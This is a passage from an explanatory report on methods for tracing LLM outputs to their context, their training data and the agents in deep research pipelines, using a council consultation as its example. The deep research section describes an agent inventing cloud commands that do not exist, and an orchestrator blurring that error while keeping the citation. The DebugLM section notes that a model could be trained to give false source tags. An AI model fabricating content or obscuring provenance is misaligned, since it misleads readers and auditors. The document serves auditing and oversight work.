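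The problem would be worse in a real consultation, where many residents make the same complaint. Suppose ten residents report late ambulances, and any one of their statements is enough to raise the probability to 0.88. If a coin toss decides whether to remove each statement, all ten are removed in only 1 run in 1,024, so 32 runs have about a 3% chance of including such a removal. ContextCite would then usually give all ten residents scores near zero, and the deletions set aside for checking would almost certainly not include that removal either. Shapley values would divide the 0.60 into ten scores of 0.06. That is fair to the residents as individuals, but a single statement that added 0.10 would outrank each of them, so the most common complaint could look like the least important one. An auditor would have to sort the statements by topic first and delete the whole group to see the complaint's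 real effect.

This pattern also appears in experiments. Chen and colleagues report that leave-one-out gave duplicated sentences scores near zero, and *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same drop in scores among AI agents that share a task when each agent has an identical clone. Trinh and colleagues measured how much accuracy Qwen3-32B gained from six segments of text. The segment that ContextCite ranked highest produced 57% of the gain on its own, but removing it from the full context reduced the gain by only 7%, presumably because other segments held similar information.

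The Shapley value handles duplicates better but takes more computation. An exact calculation for *n* parts needs 2ⁿ runs, which is feasible for the bridge but not for a real consultation. Chen and colleagues therefore sample random orders, typically 50 for about ten sentences, or some 500 evaluations. With 50 orders, their error bound guarantees with 95% confidence only that each score is within about 0.49 of the exact value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Typical errors will be much smaller, but guaranteeing 0.05 would take about 4,800 orders. This many evaluations is practical because each one runs a small network that predicts which sentences are useful for a question. The resulting scores don't show what influenced a particular answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from random deletions similar to their own. ContextCite found parts with a larger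 top-*k* drop than Kernel SHAP did, especially with few runs.

### Information the model already holds

Deletion also has little effect if the model can produce the sentence from its weights. Llama-3-8B, given an article about the Australian politician Robert Askin, correctly answered that Askin had represented the Liberal Party. The opening of the article names the party and got the highest ContextCite score, but that score was only 0.04. Keeping the passage therefore raised the odds of the answer by about 4%. A score this low could mean that the model already knew the fact or that other sentences in the article revealed it.

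Trinh and colleagues separated these explanations by controlling what the models had learned. They collected 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity and gave each one six segments of relevant text. Three segments came from texts on which they then fine-tuned (further trained) the models, and three came from texts they left out of this training. Without any context, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Llama-3-8B from 42.2% to 76.6% and that of Qwen3-8B from 53.8% to 96.8%, so the models had clearly learned the material.

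The researchers ranked the six segments before and after fine-tuning, using ContextCite and three other methods on three models. The other methods were AttriBoT, a faster version of leave-one-out; TracLLM, which searches long contexts by deleting large blocks and then smaller ones; and TokenShapley, which computes Shapley-style values from the model's internal activations. Agreement between the two rankings ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. The measure depends mostly on the top few places. Two random orderings of six segments would score about 0.33, so the lowest results are hardly better than chance.

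Some instability is expected. A model that answers 97% of the questions without context depends little on any segment, so all six scores should be close to zero and their order is mostly noise. A comparison with a model fine-tuned on unrelated text would have shown how much rankings shift for other reasons. Trinh and colleagues require a stable ranking because, in their view, a segment that contributes to a correct answer still contributes after the model has learned its content. That is reasonable for a measure of support, but a segment's influence may well change when the model does.

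The scores also failed to show which segments the model had learned, with a best result of 0.52, close to chance. Under the rule used for these guesses, a high score indicated that the model relied on the context, and a low score indicated that its weights already covered the content. But many segments may have scored low because they were irrelevant, since a multiple-choice question may depend on a fact in only one of the six. The raw scores did about as badly at every cut-off, so the choice of cut-off does not explain the failure.

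In the same study, ContextCite reached an LDS of 0.97 on a separate set of questions about Wikipedia articles. The two results are compatible because LDS measures how well the scores predict the effect of deleting text, and ContextCite fits its scores to predict that effect. Deleting a passage doesn't remove the copy of the information in the model's weights, so a method can predict the effects of deletions almost perfectly and still be useless for telling whether the model drew on the context or on its memory.

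### Is a low score a mistake?

Defenders of ContextCite can argue that a low score is correct in these cases, because removing statements 1 and 2 changes nothing if the model would have written "The closure delays ambulances" without them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe the behaviour as unintuitive but do not count it as an error. Trinh and colleagues partly concede the point by distinguishing the contribution of a segment's text from the contribution of the knowledge in it. The methods they tested measure only the contribution of the text.

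The answer about the text can be more useful to a council, because scores near zero for every statement would suggest that the model might have reported late ambulances whatever the residents had written.

But the reply is weaker than it seems, because an input's content can influence an output even when removing the input would make no difference. When Abbas and colleagues changed numbers in passages, Qwen2.5-7B usually used the new number even when it could produce the original from its weights, so it was evidently reading the passages. Deleting the passages would probably have left most of the original numbers in place, so the passages would have scored low. A low ContextCite score therefore shows that the model could do without a passage, but not that it ignored the passage.

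An auditor can run both tests. If the finding remains after statements 1 and 2 are deleted, the auditor can replace the ambulances in both statements with fire engines. If the model then writes "The closure delays fire engines", it was using the residents' statements. If it still writes about ambulances, it was probably drawing on its weights. The edit has to cover both statements, because an unedited one could supply the original answer. It also has to be believable, since models sometimes reject an implausible change.

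### Reading the model's internals

Other researchers look inside the model for signs of which information it used. When a model could either read a fact in a document or recall it, its internal activity might differ depending on which it did, even though the output is the same.

*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIRAGE, a method with two steps. The first step finds the words in the answer that depend on the documents. It compares the model's probabilities for the next word with and without the documents, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. MIRAGE keeps words whose divergence is more than one standard deviation above the average for that answer. In the second step, it finds the word the model would have been most likely to choose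 without the documents in place of each of these words, and uses gradients to measure how strongly each word in the documents favoured the actual choice over the alternative. It then cites the documents that contain the 5% of words with the strongest effect.

MIRAGE agreed with human annotators in 83.4% of judgments on average over five languages. A separate model that checks whether one text implies another reached 84.2%, with the help of machine translation. On long answers by the model Zephyr, MIRAGE's citations scored an F1 of 45.6, compared with 30.6 for the citations that the model wrote itself, but on LLaMA 2 the scores were 27.6 and 26.0. In all these comparisons, the annotators and the automatic judge assessed whether a document supported the answer, so the results don't confirm that MIRAGE found the documents that influenced the answer.

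In one of Qi and colleagues' examples, a model explaining library alarms wrote that entering a code on the keypad can prevent false alarms. The model cited a document that described using a code to stop an alarm after it had gone off, while MIRAGE cited nothing. Qi and colleagues count this in MIRAGE's favour because the document doesn't support the claim. But the question was about bar codes on library books, so the model most likely got the keypad code from that document and misread it. If so, MIRAGE missed an influence, and the model's citation identified it despite being incorrect.

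When several documents repeat a fact, MIRAGE can cite all of them, whereas leave-one-out can give each a score of zero. Qi and colleagues list this as a limitation of MIRAGE, but residents who made the same complaint might prefer it to a score of zero. MIRAGE's first step compares the answer's probabilities with and without the documents. If the fact is already in the model's weights, the probabilities barely change and MIRAGE may cite nothing.

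*Reading Citations from Attention*, an anonymous conference submission, finds citations without removing any of the input. A language model contains many attention heads, units that each compute how strongly the current word draws on earlier ones. A few of them, called retrieval heads, mainly find relevant text in long documents. The researchers tested the heads on 200 sample documents and chose the one whose attention most often fell on the sentence that matched the answer in meaning. They then recorded that head's attention while the model wrote new answers, and cited the sentences that received most of it. If the attention was spread too thinly, they cited nothing. The citations scored 82.7 to 86.4 F1 on four models. LongCite-8B, a model trained specifically to cite, scored 72.0 with its own citations and 86.4 with those taken from its attention.

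GPT-4o judged whether the cited sentences supported the answers, so this test also measures support. The researchers had also chosen the head because it tended to point to supporting sentences. They call the method faithful, but they did not delete or edit the cited sentences to see whether the answer changed. The draft's limitations section describes a different project, on merging fine-tuned models, which is another reason for caution.

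Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained a probe to detect whether a model used its context or its weights, which Trinh and colleagues found existing scores could not do. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. To get training examples with known answers, they first tested which names from Wikipedia a model could recall. If the model could recall a name, they removed it from the passage, so that the model had to use its weights. Otherwise, they left it in, so that the model had to use the passage. Probes for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached F1 scores of up to 0.96, and were right 92 to 99% of the time on two other sets of questions.

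When both the context and the weights contained the answer, the probe classified 87.1% of answers as coming from the context. There is no independent way to check these classifications, so the figure depends on the probe's accuracy. In the probe's training data, the answer appeared in the prompt for every context example and no memory example, so the probe may partly detect whether the answer's words are present. Brink and colleagues tested for this by placing the correct answer in an unrelated passage. The probe's score fell to 0.724, which is well above chance but low enough to suggest that 87.1% is somewhat too high. Still, in the editing experiment, Qwen2.5-7B followed the edited passage for 191 of 220 claims (86.8%) whose answers were in both the context and the weights. The two experiments used different questions and methods, so the close match is partly luck, but both results suggest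 that small models usually read an answer from the context when they could also have recalled it.

The probe can only tell whether an answer came from the context or the model's weights, so it can't identify which resident's statement the model used. It also works on short factual answers that contain a clear name, which a finding drawn from many statements doesn't have.

### Access and cost

| Method | Result | Access needed | Work needed |
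|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | A score for each part | Probability of a given text | One run per part |
| ContextCite | A score for each part | Probability of a given text | 32 runs or more |
| Shapley value | A score for each part | Probability of a given text | Hundreds of runs or more |
| MIRAGE | Documents behind each word | Word probabilities and gradients | Runs with and without the documents, plus gradients |
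| Retrieval head | Source sentences for each clause | Attention while the model answers | One calibration per model |
| Probe | Context or weights | Activations while the model answers | Training data and a new probe for each model |

Gradients can also reduce the computation that leave-one-out needs. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* presents an algorithm that estimates all the leave-one-out scores. The number of runs it needs depends on the accuracy required and does not keep growing with the length of the context. The algorithm relies on an assumption about how smoothly the output changes as parts of the context are gradually removed, and the researchers tested it on a model with only 1 billion parameters. Since it approximates leave-one-out, it would also give duplicated statements scores near zero.

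An organisation that runs an open model on its own computers can save the model's attention readings along with its answer, so an auditor could examine them years later without rerunning the model. MIRAGE and ContextCite can work on an old answer, but they need the same version of the model.

ContextCite works without the model's weights, but it requires the probability of an answer that the auditor supplies. A service may return probabilities only for text it has just generated, or none at all. The auditor can then estimate the probability from repeated answers, which takes 512 requests at 16 answers for each of 32 deletions. At a true probability of 0.88, an estimate from 16 answers has a standard error of about 0.08. That is precise enough to detect the fall to 0.30 when both ambulance statements are missing, but far too imprecise to detect the 0.02 that leave-one-out assigns to each statement.

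## OLMoTrace and influence functions: tracing answers to training data

If an auditor deletes every statement about ambulances and the model still writes "The closure delays ambulances", the finding most likely comes from the model's weights. The auditor may then want to know which training texts led to it, a task researchers call training data attribution. This is harder than scoring the residents' statements, because testing the effect of deleting a statement takes one new run of the model, while doing the same for a training document requires training the model again. Repeating that for billions of documents would be too expensive.

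Researchers have two main ways to trace an answer to training data without retraining the model. They can search the data for text that resembles the answer, or use calculus to estimate what retraining would have shown.

### Searching the training text

The Allen Institute for AI, or Ai2, publishes the full training data of its OLMo language models. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that finds word-for-word matches between an OLMo model's answer and that data. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, the data comprise 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tool works as follows:

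1. **Index the training text.** The index sorts every position in the text by the words that follow it, much as a dictionary sorts its entries. Ai2 does this once, in advance.
2. **Find shared spans.** For each starting point in the answer, the tool looks up where the rest of the answer would stand in the sorted list. The longest match must begin at one of the two neighbouring entries, so one lookup is enough. The tool drops matches that run past the end of a sentence, break a word or lie inside a longer match.
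3. **Keep the distinctive spans.** The tool multiplies together how common each token in a span is, which gives long spans with rare words the lowest values. It keeps the lowest-scoring spans, about one for every 20 tokens in the answer.
4. **Fetch the documents.** It retrieves up to ten documents for each span, choosing at random if there are more, and merges spans that overlap.
5. **Rank the documents.** It compares each document with the user's question and the model's answer using BM25, a standard search formula that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight.

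Because the list is sorted, the tool can search it by repeated halving, which narrows 4.6 trillion entries to one in about 42 steps. Reading the text from start to finish would take trillions of steps. Liu and colleagues timed the tool on 98 conversations with answers averaging 458 tokens. Finding the spans and fetching the documents took an average of 4.46 seconds on one machine with 40 terabytes of fast storage.

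A human expert rated the relevance of the top five documents for each conversation from 0 to 3. The first document averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43. GPT-4o's ratings averaged slightly lower, at 1.73 and 1.28, and mostly matched the expert's on which documents were more relevant. The researchers then adjusted the tool until GPT-4o's averages reached 1.82 and 1.50. Because they used GPT-4o's ratings both to guide the changes and to measure the result, the real improvement may be smaller.

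### What a match shows

A match shows that the words were in the training data, so the model could have learned them there. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it.

Suppose OLMoTrace finds "adds ten minutes to their journeys" in an old newspaper article. If thousands of other documents contain the same phrase, the model would have learned it without that article. Or the model may have copied the phrase from statement 2 in the council's consultation. OLMoTrace searches only the training data, so it would highlight the newspaper article either way. An auditor tracing a synthesis should first check the supplied documents for the phrase.

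The lack of a match is also weak evidence, because a model can reword what it learned. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions, where each new name interrupts a match. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a renamed item. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it trailed by 29.7 to 45.3 points on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranked. A synthesis also rewords its sources, so OLMoTrace would probably have similar trouble tracing it.

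Matches may also miss the most important part of the answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on moral judgments by OLMo-2-32B. Of the words that matched training text, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its decision. A decision is usually much shorter than the reasoning behind it, which partly explains its low share. But an auditor would learn very little from these matches about why the model reached its decision.

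### Deriving the influence function

Influence functions are meant to measure cause by estimating how a model's answer would change if one training example had counted slightly more or less. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017.

Write θ for the model's weights and *L*(*z*, θ) for its loss on a text *z*. The loss is low when the model gives the text a high probability. Training looks for the weights θ* that minimise the average loss over all *n* training examples:

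θ* minimises (1/*n*) × [*L*(*z₁*, θ) + … + *L*(*zₙ*, θ)]

Now give one example *z* a little extra weight ε. Training would end at slightly different weights, θ(ε), which minimise

average loss + ε × *L*(*z*, θ)

At a minimum the slope is zero, so the slope of the average loss and the slope of the extra term must cancel. The slope of a loss with respect to the weights is its gradient, written ∇*L*. Near θ*, the gradient of the average loss is approximately *H* × (θ(ε) − θ*), where *H* is the Hessian, a table that describes how the average loss curves. This gives

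*H* × (θ(ε) − θ*) + ε × ∇*L*(*z*) ≈ 0

and therefore

θ(ε) − θ* ≈ −ε × *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

To find the effect on an answer *q*, multiply this shift in the weights by the gradient of the answer's loss:

change in *L*(*q*) ≈ −ε × ∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Removing the example altogether corresponds to ε = −1/*n*, so the answer's loss should rise by

(1/*n*) × ∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

A positive result means that the example made the answer more likely, and a negative result means that it made the answer less likely.

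Suppose a model has a single weight, its estimate of the ambulance delay in minutes, which it learned by averaging 100 reports. The average is 6, and the loss is half the squared error. One report gave a delay of 16 minutes, and an auditor wants to know how it affected the loss on an answer of 10 minutes. The gradients are 6 − 16 = −10 for the report and 6 − 10 = −4 for the answer, and *H* is 1. The formula predicts that removing the report raises the answer's loss by (−4) × (−10) ÷ 100, or 0.40. Removing it lowers the average to 5.90 and raises the loss from 8.00 to 8.41, an increase of 0.41.

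In a real model, the gradient contains one number for every weight. If the gradients of a training example and an answer point in similar directions, training on the example also makes the answer more likely. The inverse Hessian adjusts for how strongly the rest of the training data constrains the weights. One example can move the weights a long way in directions where the average loss curves gently, but less where it curves steeply, because the same change would raise the average loss more.

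### Approximating the Hessian

A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, too many to store, let alone invert. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, compare three common approximations:

- **GradSim** leaves the Hessian out and compares the gradients directly.
- **TrackStar** compresses the gradients and estimates the curvature from how their entries vary together.
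- **K-FAC** treats each layer of the model separately and represents its curvature with two much smaller tables. A refinement called EK-FAC corrects these with another pass over the training data.

Even an exact calculation might not predict the effect of retraining. The derivation assumes that training reached a true minimum, but developers usually stop before that, and the loss of a neural network can curve downwards in some directions. The usual mathematical fixes make the formula computable but also change what it estimates. Retraining is also noisy. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prototype Language Models* that training the same model twice can produce different results, so the effect of one example can be hidden by the variation between runs.

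In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues became the first to apply influence functions at the scale of large language models, using the EK-FAC approximation. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Grosse's team read through the highest-ranked examples and concluded that surface features affected the scores more than meaning did. A later study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters also used EK-FAC to look for documents that supported factual answers, and found them among the 500 highest-ranked documents in only 30 to 55% of cases. A document can support an answer without having influenced it, so its absence from the top 500 is not necessarily an error. Researchers need retraining experiments to determine whether it is.

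### Retraining without the selected examples

The most direct check is to remove the highest-ranked documents, retrain the model, and see whether it still gives the answer. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, did this with FTRACE-TREX, a set of factual questions and documents for fine-tuning a model. As *TRAK* (2023) explains, the test uses only facts that the model gets right after fine-tuning but not before, so the fine-tuning documents must have made the difference. Yu and colleagues repeated the retraining eight times to average out random variation.

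They compared three standard methods with corrected versions of each. One of the three was TRAK, which compresses gradients by random projection. The table gives the drop in accuracy after they removed the largest number of documents. A bigger drop means the method found documents that mattered more.

| Method | Drop with the standard score | Drop with the corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-Dot (gradients compared directly) | 7% | 23% |
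| TRAK | 8% | 40% |
| EK-FAC | 30% | 46% |

The main correction changes the loss used to compute the gradients. Language models train on cross-entropy, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of the correct next token. Yu and colleagues replaced it with the negative log-odds, −ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). The two gradients point in the same direction but differ in size:

gradient of cross-entropy = (1 − *p*) × gradient of negative log-odds

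If the model predicts a token with a probability of 0.99, cross-entropy shrinks its gradient to a hundredth of the log-odds value. A model that has learned a fact well assigns high probability to the words that state it, so the words that matter most contribute very little to the score. In one example, a training document that taught the rule behind an answer ranked 1,499th out of 1,500 with cross-entropy and 12th with the correction.

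The corrected score is no longer strictly the influence function derived above, because training did use cross-entropy. It probably works better because the model was less confident earlier in training, when it learned the fact from the document. The standard score uses only the final weights, so it doesn't account for that lower confidence. For Grad-Dot and EK-FAC, the researchers also scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens, but this made little difference on these questions.

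Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, so the model could have learned them only from the fine-tuning documents. For each method, they then measured the share of documents stating a fact that the method found. When one document stated each fact, standard TRAK found about 90% of these documents, but with 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found less than 10%. EK-FAC's share fell from 70% to 45%. When the researchers added irrelevant documents that imitated the wording of the questions, TRAK found almost none of the relevant ones.

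Some of this decline may reflect a real drop in each document's influence. If 50 documents teach the same fact, removing any one of them changes little, just as removing one of the two ambulance statements did. But repetition can't explain the whole failure. In a test with 50 relevant documents per fact and added distractors, the corrected version of Grad-Dot found all the relevant documents, while the uncorrected version found 1% of them.

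### Removing the evidence first

Sindlinger and colleagues reversed the order of the check. They first chose a property, such as a grammatical construction, removed every training sentence that their filters identified as having it, and trained a second model on the rest. They kept the test cases that only the full model got right, which suggests that it had learned them from the removed sentences. They then checked whether influence functions found those sentences.

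The models resembled GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and the largest was trained on 5.6 billion tokens. For constructions like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences came from the removed set. For reflexives like "The boy hurt himself", the figure was at most 30%, while BM25 reached 100%, presumably because "himself" is easy to search for. Some of the remaining sentences were still reasonable results. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" is not a reflexive, but it could help a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself".

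Facts were harder to trace. To test a fact such as Paris being the capital of France, the researchers removed every sentence they could find that named both places. Accuracy on facts covered by Wikipedia fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%, so other sentences must have been enough for most of the answers. Even for the 261 facts that the second model failed to learn, at most 26% of the ten highest-ranked sentences named both parts of the fact, such as the place and its country. With K-FAC, 66% named only one. An auditor who asked why the model linked Paris to France would mostly see sentences that mention just one of them.

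These results also depend on a wrong version for comparison, which an auditor rarely has. The researchers ranked each sentence by how much more it influenced the correct version than the wrong one. Without that comparison, the rankings for facts changed little, but those for reflexives got much worse. The researchers trained each model only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs.

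*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) presents DABGO, a method for tracing a model's answer to its training data. DABGO briefly trains one copy of the model to make the answer more likely and another to make it less likely. It then ranks the training passages by how much the loss on each passage differs between the two copies. For four sentences from a model trained on literary texts, the researchers removed the 20 to 100 highest-ranked passages and retrained the model from scratch. This raised the loss on the sentences more than removing the passages chosen by BM25, TrackStar or a text-similarity method.

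Four sentences are too few to establish much, so most of the evidence for DABGO comes from a test that needs less compute. The test trains the finished model for one more step on the selected passages and measures how much the probability of the answer changes. On Wikipedia text, the single passage that DABGO ranked highest changed it by 134%, compared with 159% for BM25 and 4% for TrackStar. For larger selections, DABGO beat BM25. But the test favours DABGO, because both rely on a few extra training steps from the finished model. The results also don't show how the passages affected the model during its original training.

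Even a good estimate of influence may not predict what will happen if a developer changes the training data. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effects of removing or reweighting examples. A high influence score therefore gives an auditor a reason to examine a document, but retraining gives much stronger evidence of whether it mattered.

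### Traceprop: saving gradients during training

Influence methods usually start from a finished model and recompute the gradient of every training example, since the gradients computed during training were discarded. *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) describes a tool that saves a compressed copy of each gradient during training and gathers the information needed for K-FAC at the same time.

Nautiyal tested Traceprop while fine-tuning Pythia models with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. On a model with 1 billion parameters, Traceprop added 2.6% to the training time. LogIX, an existing tool, added 10.7% in its fastest configuration and 147.9% in its default one. On a model with 6.9 billion parameters, Traceprop added 11.3% and the fastest LogIX configuration added 27.0%.

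Nautiyal checked quality with the linear datamodeling score, this time retraining on random subsets of the training data instead of deleting parts of a prompt. This took hundreds of retraining runs, so the test used a much smaller model than the speed tests. Traceprop scored 0.641 and LogIX 0.639, a statistical tie. On a model with 160 million parameters, random variation between runs was too large for any method to stand out. Traceprop also did no better than simpler measures at finding mislabelled examples or examples planted to corrupt the model.

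Traceprop therefore reduces the computation needed for influence scores but doesn't make the scores more accurate. It also records which file each example came from, so an auditor could trace a score back to a document. But the developer has to switch it on before training and keep the saved gradients for an auditor to use them later.

### DebugLM: training a model to name its sources

*DebugLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains models to name the dataset behind an answer. It gives each dataset its own tag and trains on two versions of every example, one with the ordinary question and answer and one with a debugging marker before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. A developer who adds the marker to a new question gets the answer followed by a tag.

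The five datasets included medical questions, safety tests and facts about fictitious authors. On new questions, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-3-8B gave the right tag about 96% of the time. A separate 1-billion-parameter classifier, which had no part in writing the answers, did slightly better, at 98 to 99%. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the tags identify what influenced the answers, because the models could have learned to recognise which kind of question belongs to which dataset.

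Mo and colleagues tried to rule this out by turning some of the questions into multiple choice, so that the answer was a single letter. DebugLM still gave the right tags, while methods that compared the answer with the training text failed. But DebugLM also received the question, which still reveals the subject. A stronger test would be to remove one dataset, retrain the model, and check whether the answers tagged with that dataset change.

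The researchers also asked questions that required information from two sources. They sampled ten outputs for each question and counted a success if both correct tags appeared anywhere among them. DebugLM succeeded more than 99% of the time, but this measure doesn't penalise wrong tags, so an auditor who found four different tags across the ten outputs would still have to work out which two were correct.

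DebugLM can't trace answers from a model already trained without tags. Mo and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately train a model to give false tags, so an auditor would need other evidence that the developer had assigned them honestly.

### Steerling: retrieving similar text

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs. It connects an answer with training data by retrieving similar passages, and does not estimate what would have happened without them. Guide Labs split about 1.5 trillion tokens of training text into 11 billion chunks. A separate model turned each chunk into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists.

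The full embeddings would take up about 45 terabytes. Compressing each one from 4,096 bytes to 64 reduced the index to 808 gigabytes, which a single computer can store. To check that the search still worked, the researchers looked up 1,000 chunks already in the index. The correct chunk appeared among the first ten results 96.8% of the time. The test didn't measure how often the results for a new answer include a passage that influenced it.

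Unlike OLMoTrace, a search by meaning could match "The closure delays ambulances" with "Emergency vehicles lost time after the bridge shut". It could also return many articles about other bridges, even if those articles had no particular effect on the answer.

Even finding a document that supports an answer is difficult when the wording differs. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained nine models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and their variants, then asked about the facts in them. Some questions used role play, irrelevant text or indirect wording to hide the connection to the articles. The best of 11 existing search methods placed a correct document among its first ten results for 37.3% of the answers. Their own ranking model, trained for the task, reached 52.2%. Its training included decoy articles that kept the subject and style of the original but left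 out or changed the relevant facts.

Ley and colleagues, including researchers at Guide Labs, also designed PRISM, a language model that is easier to trace. It builds each prediction partly from a small set of learned patterns called prototypes. Training keeps every prototype close to a group of real training passages, and the model's calculations show how much each prototype contributed to the next word. The researchers report that attribution through prototypes is about 500 times faster than standard gradient methods using the same memory. PRISM models with up to 1.6 billion parameters had an average accuracy within 2.5 percentage points of ordinary models. The prototypes leave part of each prediction unexplained, and the groups of passages show what a prototype resembles but not which passage created it.

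### How far the methods agree

An auditor could have more confidence in a result if several methods pointed to the same documents. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) tested for this agreement among 12 methods, using seven models and five sets of training data. The methods belonged to four families, which used gradients, the model's internal activations, embeddings from a separate model, or shared words. For each combination of model and data, Schoenegger and Roth compared the methods' scores on 1,000 random documents.

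Methods from different families agreed little on the order of all the documents, and this held across models of different sizes and makers. A second test used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Between families, only pairs of a word-based method and an embedding method passed 65%.

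Schoenegger and Roth suggest that methods with different overall rankings may still agree on which of two documents matters more, which could explain why earlier studies found that the methods perform similarly in practice. But Schoenegger and Roth's test also counts systematic disagreement as success. It fits a separate prediction rule for each answer, so if one method's order is exactly the reverse of another's, the rule can reverse it and score 100%. This probably explains why gradient methods with and without the Hessian had almost no overall correlation on average, yet one predicted the other well. Their rankings may match for some answers and be reversed for others, which would be a serious problem for anyone asking whether a document made an answer more or less likely.

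Some disagreement between the methods is reasonable because they measure different things. Shared words and similar meanings are closer to evidence of support, while gradients are meant to estimate influence. An auditor should therefore choose the method that fits the question, if possible before seeing any results. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could otherwise try several methods and report whichever supports the claim they want to make.

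### Which models outsiders can trace

All of these methods need the training data, and most need the weights too. The developers of the leading commercial models publish neither. Anyone can download and run open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen, but the developers have not released their full training data.

The OLMo family is the clearest exception. OLMoTrace launched with three OLMo models, including OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, and covers the data from every stage of their training. Ai2 has also published the training data for the newer Olmo 3. Anyone can use OLMoTrace on Ai2's website, and another developer could run the software on its own model if it had the full training data. EleutherAI's Pythia models also have documented training data, which makes them useful for research, but they are older and smaller, so they are less useful for summarising a consultation.

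Open data doesn't make every method practical. Liu and colleagues consider influence functions too computationally demanding for trillions of tokens. Sindlinger and colleagues scored only a sample of about 5 million sentences, even though their models were tiny by current standards. With an OLMo model, an outsider can realistically search all the training data for matching words, then estimate influence for a small selection of documents. The estimates can't identify influential documents outside that selection.

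An organisation that fine-tunes a model on its own documents is in a better position, because it holds that part of the training data and can repeat the fine-tuning. Suppose the council had fine-tuned an open-weight model on its past consultation reports. It could leave out the report on an earlier bridge closure, fine-tune again several times, and see whether "The closure delays ambulances" became less likely. If the finding stayed just as likely, the model might have learned it from the other reports or from the original training data, which the council doesn't have.

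## Deep research agents: following errors through a chain of models

In the cases so far, a single model read the inputs and wrote the synthesis. In a deep research system, some models search the web, others take notes, and one writes a long report with citations, often without having seen the pages it cites. To trace a sentence in the report, an auditor has to follow it back through every model that handled the information.

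### From web page to report

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors through three open-source systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent and William Lugoloobi's TrajectoryKit. They chose the three highest-ranked open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench, a widely used set of research tasks. Each system consists of agents, which are models with their own instructions and tools. In AI-Q, the work passes through four kinds:

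1. The planner runs some searches and drafts an outline.
2. The searcher, a commercial search service called Tavily, fetches the top three pages for each query. It returns extracts from each page and one short summary of all three.
3. Researcher agents read the extracts and summaries and write notes with citations.
4. The orchestrator, which directs the other agents, writes the final report from the plan and the notes.

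MS-Agent summarises each page separately. It also has a reporter agent, which drafts the report chapter by chapter before the orchestrator edits it. TrajectoryKit uses the same small model, gpt-oss-20b, in every role, whereas the other two systems give the orchestrator a stronger model than the agents whose output it receives.

Each handover condenses the material, and a source can get lost or altered. MS-Agent's searcher summarises only the first 50,000 characters of a page, so the later agents get nothing from the rest. In one AI-Q run, a researcher agent wrote in a note that PwC's $1 billion investment in AI was about 0.5% of its annual fee income, and cited PwC's press release. The release supports the $1 billion, but the percentage came from other documents that the note didn't cite. In another run, the orchestrator copied a point about Berkshire Hathaway from a note but left out the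 note's citation of the company's 1992 shareholder letter.

Condensing a note can also hide an error. One researcher agent invented a procedure for scheduling Google cloud servers, including commands that don't appear in the documentation it cited. The orchestrator shortened this to a vague recommendation and kept the link. An expert would probably have spotted the false commands in the researcher's note, but the sentence in the report gives a reader much less to check.

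### Checking each agent against its own inputs

The usual test of a research report compares each sentence with the pages it cites. This can reveal a bad citation, but not which agent caused it. Hirsch and colleagues instead compare each agent's sentences with the inputs that the agent received. If an agent faithfully repeats an error from its inputs, the error doesn't count against it. For each sentence, GPT-5 mini acts as the judge and works through five steps:

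1. Find all the passages in the agent's inputs that support the sentence. If they don't fully support it, the error is a hallucination.
2. Identify the citations that belong to each passage.
3. Set aside the passages without citations. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the error is uncited input reliance.
4. Identify the citations that belong to the sentence itself. If there are none, the error is uncited output.
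5. Keep only the passages whose citations all appear with the sentence. If these don't support it, the error is insufficient citations.

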